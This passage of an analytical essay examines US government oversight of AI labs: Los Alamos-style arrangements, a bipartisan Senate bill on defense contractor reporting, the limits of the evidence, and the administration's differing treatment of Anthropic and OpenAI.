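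AI labs also serve millions of private customers, so the arrangements at Los Alamos would suit their classified work better than their business as a whole. For example, Congress could give an independent board access to information about incidents on military networks and require the defense secretary to pass on a lab's safety warnings. A more modest bipartisan Senate bill, announced in October, would direct the defense secretary to create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

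### How far the evidence reaches

All of this evidence comes from one country, and nearly all of it from one administration. Another president might use the same powers less, or a war with China might lead Trump to use many more of them. The most revealing contract terms are still redacted. The labs still train their models on private premises, with their own employees, mostly for private customers.

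Hostility to Anthropic does not fully explain the government's treatment of AI labs, though its dispute with the company might reflect a personal and political quarrel more than policy toward the industry. Two of the June restrictions fell on Anthropic's models, but OpenAI, which had much better relations with the administration, also limited a release when officials asked. This single comparison cannot establish how the government would treat every lab.

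Public disputes are also an unrepresentative sample. Anthropic's refusal led to lawsuits that exposed private emails, sworn statements and details of classified deployment. If a lab privately gave in to the same threat, outsiders would see only a signed contract and perhaps a friendly announcement.
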